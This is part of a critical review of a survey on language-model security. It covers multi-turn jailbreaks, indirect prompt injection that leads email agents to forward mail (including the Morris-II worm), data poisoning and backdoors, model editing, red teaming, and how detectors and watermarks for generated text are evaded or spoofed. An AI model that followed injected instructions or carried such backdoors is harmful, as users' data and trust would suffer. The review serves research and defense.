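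More recent attacks rely less on a single prompt. The second version adds work by Russinovich and colleagues, in which the attacker starts with an innocent question and gradually asks for more, building on the model's answers. A filter that checks each message separately could miss the attack. Li and Fung describe an automated search for effective prompts that achieved a 90% success rate on GPT-4 and Gemini across 18 tasks. These results also apply only to the models tested, as they were at the time.

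For agents, even a low success rate can be serious. If an agent encounters 100 planted instructions, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One success may also lead to others. Li and Fung describe Morris-II, an experimental worm that steals data and spreads through email assistants by indirect prompt injection.

The defenses against prompt injection that the survey describes suit an older kind of attack, which relies on a strange trigger word. One defense removes words from the prompt one at a time and checks how the output changes, and another filters out words that look out of place. These methods can catch a trigger word, but they may miss an injected instruction to forward some emails, because it may consist entirely of ordinary English.

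Li and Fung mention a more suitable defense called MELON, which uses masked re-execution: it runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still tries to forward the emails, the instruction probably came from something it read. Li and Fung regard this and related methods as first steps. Researchers have defeated many published defenses by designing new attacks tailored to them, so a good score against old attacks is weak evidence of safety.

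### What became of the seven proposals

Later researchers took up three of the survey's seven proposals on vulnerabilities to a significant extent, though not necessarily because of the survey.

The clearest case is the proposal to study how vulnerability depends on a model's size and architecture. Souly and colleagues answered much of the question about size, at least for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The models they trained from scratch all had the same general design, so their experiments added little about architecture.

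Abdali et al. also proposed studying whether fine-tuning magnifies or reduces a model's existing weaknesses. Souly and colleagues, and researchers working on emergent misalignment, have since found good evidence that fine-tuning can introduce new weaknesses. Its effect on existing ones is less clear. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive, and leave the question for future work.

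Researchers have also studied prompt injection in more complex settings, as the survey recommended. The worm and the masked re-execution defense both involve agents, and the survey's second version cites several other studies of agents. That version could have replaced the recommendation with a more specific one, such as studying how to stop an agent from following instructions in the documents it reads.

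The survey's proposal to go beyond classification tasks was already partly out of date when it was made. Wan and colleagues, whom the survey cites, had tested poisoned models on 119 unfamiliar tasks, including generating titles and rewriting questions. The survey also lists sentiment analysis as an alternative to classification, although it is usually a classification task.

The proposal to combine several defenses against backdoors has less evidence behind it. It suggests filtering prompts and using specialized models to spot suspicious instructions, but it is unclear why a filter would stop a trigger like "James Bond". Li and Fung report on a benchmark of eight backdoor strategies in which attacks worked with as few as 15 to 100 poisoned examples, and defenses applied after training often failed to remove the backdoors.

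The proposal on the diversity of training data also remains largely open. Wan and colleagues found that poison was more effective when spread over more tasks, which is useful to attackers. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data but did not test whether more varied data makes a model harder to poison. The remaining proposal, to identify and mitigate "emerging risks", is too broad to tell whether researchers have carried it out.

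## Editing models, red teaming and detecting generated text

A developer who finds that a finished model gives wrong or harmful answers may not want to pay to retrain it. The survey's mitigation chapter covers two cheaper responses, editing the model and deliberately attacking it to find more faults. It then covers the detection of generated text, which takes up most of the chapter and is where the survey contradicts itself most often.

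### Changing a single fact

ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, changes a fact inside the model. Its inventors, Meng and colleagues, first looked for the place where the model recalls the fact. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject so that it lost the answer, then restored the original values one location at a time and noted where the answer came back. The feedforward layers in the middle of the network mattered most. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and ROME replaces W with

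W + u·vᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers, chosen so that the input representing the subject now produces the new fact. For any other input x, the output changes by u times the dot product of v and x, which is small if x has little in common with v. In principle, the edit therefore leaves other facts alone. A later method, MEMIT, spreads thousands of such edits over several layers.

SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and stores corrections in a separate memory. When a question arrives, a classifier checks whether a stored correction applies. If one does, a second model uses it to answer; otherwise, the original model answers. Abdali and colleagues write that relevant edits are "incorporated into the model", which wrongly suggests that the model's weights change. This matters for privacy because they recommend model editing as a remedy for memorization. With SERAC, a memorized phone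 number would stay in the weights, and anyone who obtained the original model alone could still extract it.

An edit also has to carry over to related facts (portability) and leave unrelated ones unchanged (locality). If a developer edits a model to say that a company has moved its head office from Lyon to Turin, the model should now place that office in Italy without moving other companies out of Lyon. Yao and colleagues tested several editing methods in 2023 and, according to the survey, found that portability, locality and efficiency all needed improvement. The survey nevertheless calls SERAC "remarkably successful", based on tests with models that were small even then.

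Abdali and colleagues propose a shared platform for comparing editing methods, though they cite a 2023 framework by Wang and colleagues that already did much of this. They also propose testing editing on more kinds of data and more layers of the network. The second proposal is more useful, because Gupta and colleagues found commonsense knowledge mostly in early layers rather than middle ones, so a method that works for facts about capital cities may fail for everyday facts.

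### Red, green, blue and purple teams

A red team attacks a model to find harmful outputs. A green team looks for cases where apparently unsafe output is useful, such as deliberately buggy code for a programming class. A blue team builds defenses, and a purple team combines attack and defense.

The survey proposes automating red teaming, partly because reading harmful output for long periods is bad for people. Its second version describes considerable progress. In one purple-team method, an attacking model repeatedly prompts for unsafe answers while a defending model learns to recognize and rebut them. Rainbow Teaming searches for attack prompts that are both varied and effective. It produced hundreds of prompts that also worked on other models, and fine-tuning a model on them made it safer without making it less helpful.

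The proposal to add more safeguards is harder to assess, because the benefit of a second safeguard depends on whether it catches attacks the first one misses. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. The survey doesn't discuss this overlap or report any measurements of combined safeguards.

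The remaining proposal on teaming is to study how attacks affect particular models. The survey bases it on a study by Ganguli and colleagues, who found that models were particularly hard to attack when they generated several answers and picked the least harmful. They also found that, among models trained with RLHF, larger ones resisted red teams better than smaller ones. Abdali and colleagues misreport the study as showing that RLHF protects a model better than picking among several answers. They are still right to ask for experiments on the limits of RLHF, since the jailbreaks of ChatGPT had already shown that it has some.

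### Detectors and paraphrasing

The survey lists five kinds of detector, but its "feature-based" kind overlaps with its "zero-shot" kind, and it cites some of the same papers for both. Of the other four, a trained detector learns from labeled examples of human and machine text. A zero-shot detector needs no such training and uses an existing model's token probabilities. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a text and checks whether they make it less probable, as they tend to when a model wrote the original. A retrieval detector searches a database of a model's past outputs for a passage with a similar meaning. A watermark detector looks for a statistical signal that the model's operator added to the text.

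In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues tested all four kinds of detector by having a second model paraphrase the generated text. Two of the results are the share of machine texts caught when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. The result for DetectGPT is its AUROC, the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

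| Detector | Before paraphrasing | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained (OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large) | 100% caught | About 92%, after one round |
| Zero-shot (DetectGPT) | AUROC 96.5% | AUROC 59.8%, after one round |
| Retrieval | Almost all caught | Below about 60%, after five rounds |
| Watermark | 99.8% caught | Below 20%, after five rounds |

The table does not rank the detectors, because the first two were tested against a small paraphraser with 222 million parameters and the other two against much larger ones that rewrote the text repeatedly. Human raters gave 89% of one paraphraser's versions high marks for grammar or general quality, but only 70% got high marks for preserving the content. That might be good enough for spam but not for an essay.

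Trained detectors held up best, but Sadasivan and colleagues suspect this was because the detectors' training data included human texts like those in the test. The survey describes work by Wang and colleagues in which detectors did well on familiar material but worse on new subjects or text from a different model.

### How a green-list watermark works

The survey explains in most detail a watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token. The lists change at every step, so readers see nothing unusual.

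With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the two would otherwise be equally likely, the green token has an 88% chance. If the red token would otherwise have a 99.9% chance and the only alternative is green, the red token still has a 99.3% chance. The watermark therefore influences the choice mainly when several tokens are plausible.

Anyone who knows the seeding rule can rebuild the lists without running the model. They count the green tokens, |S|, among all T tokens and calculate

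z = (|S| − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

A writer who doesn't know the lists should choose green tokens a share γ of the time, so the expected count in a text of T tokens is γT. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds this. With γ = 0.25, a 200-token text should have 50 green tokens. If it has 90, z is about 6.5. A 40-token text with 18 green tokens has the same green share, 45%, but its z is only about 2.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which ordinary text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. A text that is 45% green needs about 75 tokens to reach that threshold.

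In their test, with half the vocabulary green, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. Most of those it missed were highly predictable passages, often ones the model had memorized. The false positive rate also depends on whether repetitions are counted. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", using the full name 30 times in a human-written article would add 30 green tokens to the count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

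Program code is hard to watermark because much of it is predictable. Once a programmer has begun a standard loop, there may be only one sensible way to finish the line. The survey reports that Lee and colleagues found that existing watermarks were either too weak to detect in code or stopped the program from working properly. Their method, SWEET, applies the watermark only where the model has a real choice of tokens. This reduced the damage, but the code was still not as good as unwatermarked code.

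A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't adjust the model's token scores. For such companies, the survey describes a watermarking method by Yang and colleagues that assigns each word a 0 or a 1 and replaces some of the 0 words with synonyms assigned a 1. An excess of 1s then reveals the watermark.

### Does mathematics rule out detection?

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection would become harder as models improve, no matter how good the detector is. Their argument combines a theorem with a prediction about future models.

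The theorem measures how different two sources of text are by their total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of texts. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. At any given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate (the share of machine texts it flags) can exceed its false positive rate (the share of human texts it flags) by at most TV.

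AUROC is the area under a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The best possible graph starts at height TV, rises diagonally to 1 and then stays flat. The area missing from the unit square is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. When human and machine texts are equally common, even the best detector is wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time, or 40% in this example. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

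The theorem is sound, but the prediction that TV will fall as models improve has weaker support. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2 and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Merging tokens can hide differences between two sources but can't create them, so the estimates are lower limits, and the true TV may not have followed the same trend. A chatbot's developers also train it to give answers that people like, which is not the same as imitating how people write. Wang and colleagues found that detectors did best on text with a distinctive pattern, which in their tests was text from ChatGPT.

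*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the theorem but applies it to many texts at once. Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's. One post is weak evidence of who runs an account. With 100 independent posts, the detector should flag about 60 if the account is a bot and about 40 if it is a person, and a cutoff at 50 is wrong only about 2% of the time. In the theorem's terms, the TV between two collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts quadruples the number needed.

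In one experiment, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise it to only about 81%, so something else in the setup probably contributed.

This reply suits a social media account with hundreds of posts better than a single essay. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to texts that depend on one another, though detection then takes more of them, and all the texts must still come from one source. A student who writes half an essay and generates the rest breaks that assumption. The best possible detector also requires the probability of each text under both sources. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) similarly contrasts these assumptions with the usual case of one document by an unfamiliar writer. According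 to *Who Wrote This?*, extra text can't make the best detector worse, but that detector's error need not approach zero. If a model is reciting a famous speech, another page of the speech doesn't help identify who produced it.

The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and neither rules out watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark can make machine text so different from human text that their limit is close to 1. Abdali and colleagues omit this when they describe the theorem, which makes it look more damaging to watermarks than it is.

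### Can a watermark survive an attacker?

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the text. According to the survey, they proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge the quality of an answer. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

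Given these assumptions, the attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is no worse, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from the good answers and has lost its connection to the watermark. Both assumptions are plausible for an essay on a broad topic, since judging an essay is easier than writing one and there are many good essays. They are less plausible for a technical answer that only an expert could check. Sadasivan and colleagues also note that the attack preserves only quality, not meaning, so the attacker may end up with a good answer that makes different points.

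The survey's table of detection methods describes watermarking as both "the most trustworthy strategy" and "fundamentally impossible". Both phrases overstate their sources. The first comes from *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up in which Kirchenbauer and others compared their own method with retrieval and with detectors based on token probabilities. They found that watermarks benefited more from longer text than the other methods did, and that even people trying to remove a watermark failed when the text was 1,000 words long. The second phrase omits that Zhang's result applies to "strong" watermarking and rests on two assumptions.

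The formula for z helps explain why watermarks did well in that study and badly against Sadasivan's paraphrasers, which worked on passages of about 300 tokens. Suppose paraphrasing lowers the green share from 45% to 30%, where chance would give 25%. In 200 tokens, z would be only 1.6, but in 2,000 tokens it would be 5.2, well above the threshold. A more thorough paraphraser could lower the share to 25%, and then the watermark would be undetectable even in long text. It is fairer to say that a watermark works well on long text that nobody has tried hard to disguise, provided that the model's operator added one. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave it out.

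### Terms that change meaning

Some of the survey's advice on detection is hard to use because its terms change meaning between chapters. In the glossary and the detection chapter, a paraphrasing attack rewrites a model's output to hide where it came from. In the second version's chapter on attacks, the attacker paraphrases the model's input. The defenses that follow, such as rewording a prompt before the model processes it, may disrupt a jailbreak but don't help identify generated text.

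In the glossary, "spoofing" means running an altered model that imitates a well-known one, but in the detection chapter it means getting a detector to attribute human writing to a machine. Sadasivan and colleagues did the latter by querying a watermarked model a million times and working out which words tended to follow each of 181 common ones. A person could then write sentences full of green tokens, and the detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%. Retrieval detectors are even easier to fool. A malicious teacher can ask a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay, which puts a close match in the detector's database, and then accuse the student of using the chatbot.

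The second version is also inconsistent about what a retrieval detector stores. The chapter on attacks describes a database of "known human texts", while the detection chapter correctly says that the database contains text generated by LLMs. Both versions are inconsistent about data poisoning. They first say that trained detectors are vulnerable to it and that zero-shot detectors reduce the risk, but later say that zero-shot methods are vulnerable and that researchers use trained ones in response. Sadasivan and colleagues consider both kinds vulnerable, since both rely on a trained neural network.

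The survey's second version contains another error, about perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It recommends flagging prompts with low perplexity as suspicious, but ordinary prose has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity. A filter built this way would stop many normal questions and let through the strings of odd characters that some automated attacks produce. Abdali and colleagues may have been thinking of detectors for generated text, where low perplexity is a warning sign. The paper they cite for the claim, by Jiao and colleagues, is about training models in logic.

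### Five proposals on detection

Researchers have made the clearest progress on one of the survey's five proposals on detection, the one for more theory. Abdali and colleagues say that researchers have mostly overlooked the limits of detection, and the two 2026 papers have since helped clarify what the earlier results assume. The proposals for more varied datasets and more adaptable detectors address the failures Wang and colleagues found on unfamiliar material. New data will help only if developers keep collecting it, because each new model may write differently.

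The survey also calls for features that people can interpret. A watermark already nearly meets this goal, since a teacher can understand that a text has 90 green tokens when chance would give about 50. A trained detector's score is harder to explain to a student who denies using a chatbot.

The last proposal is to study the harm that false accusations cause. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 45 machine-written essays and about 10 human-written ones, so more than one accusation in six is false. The errors may also fall unevenly, and a school that knew only the overall false positive rate couldn't tell. An overall rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine-tenths of students and 5.5% for the remaining tenth, perhaps those writing in a second language.
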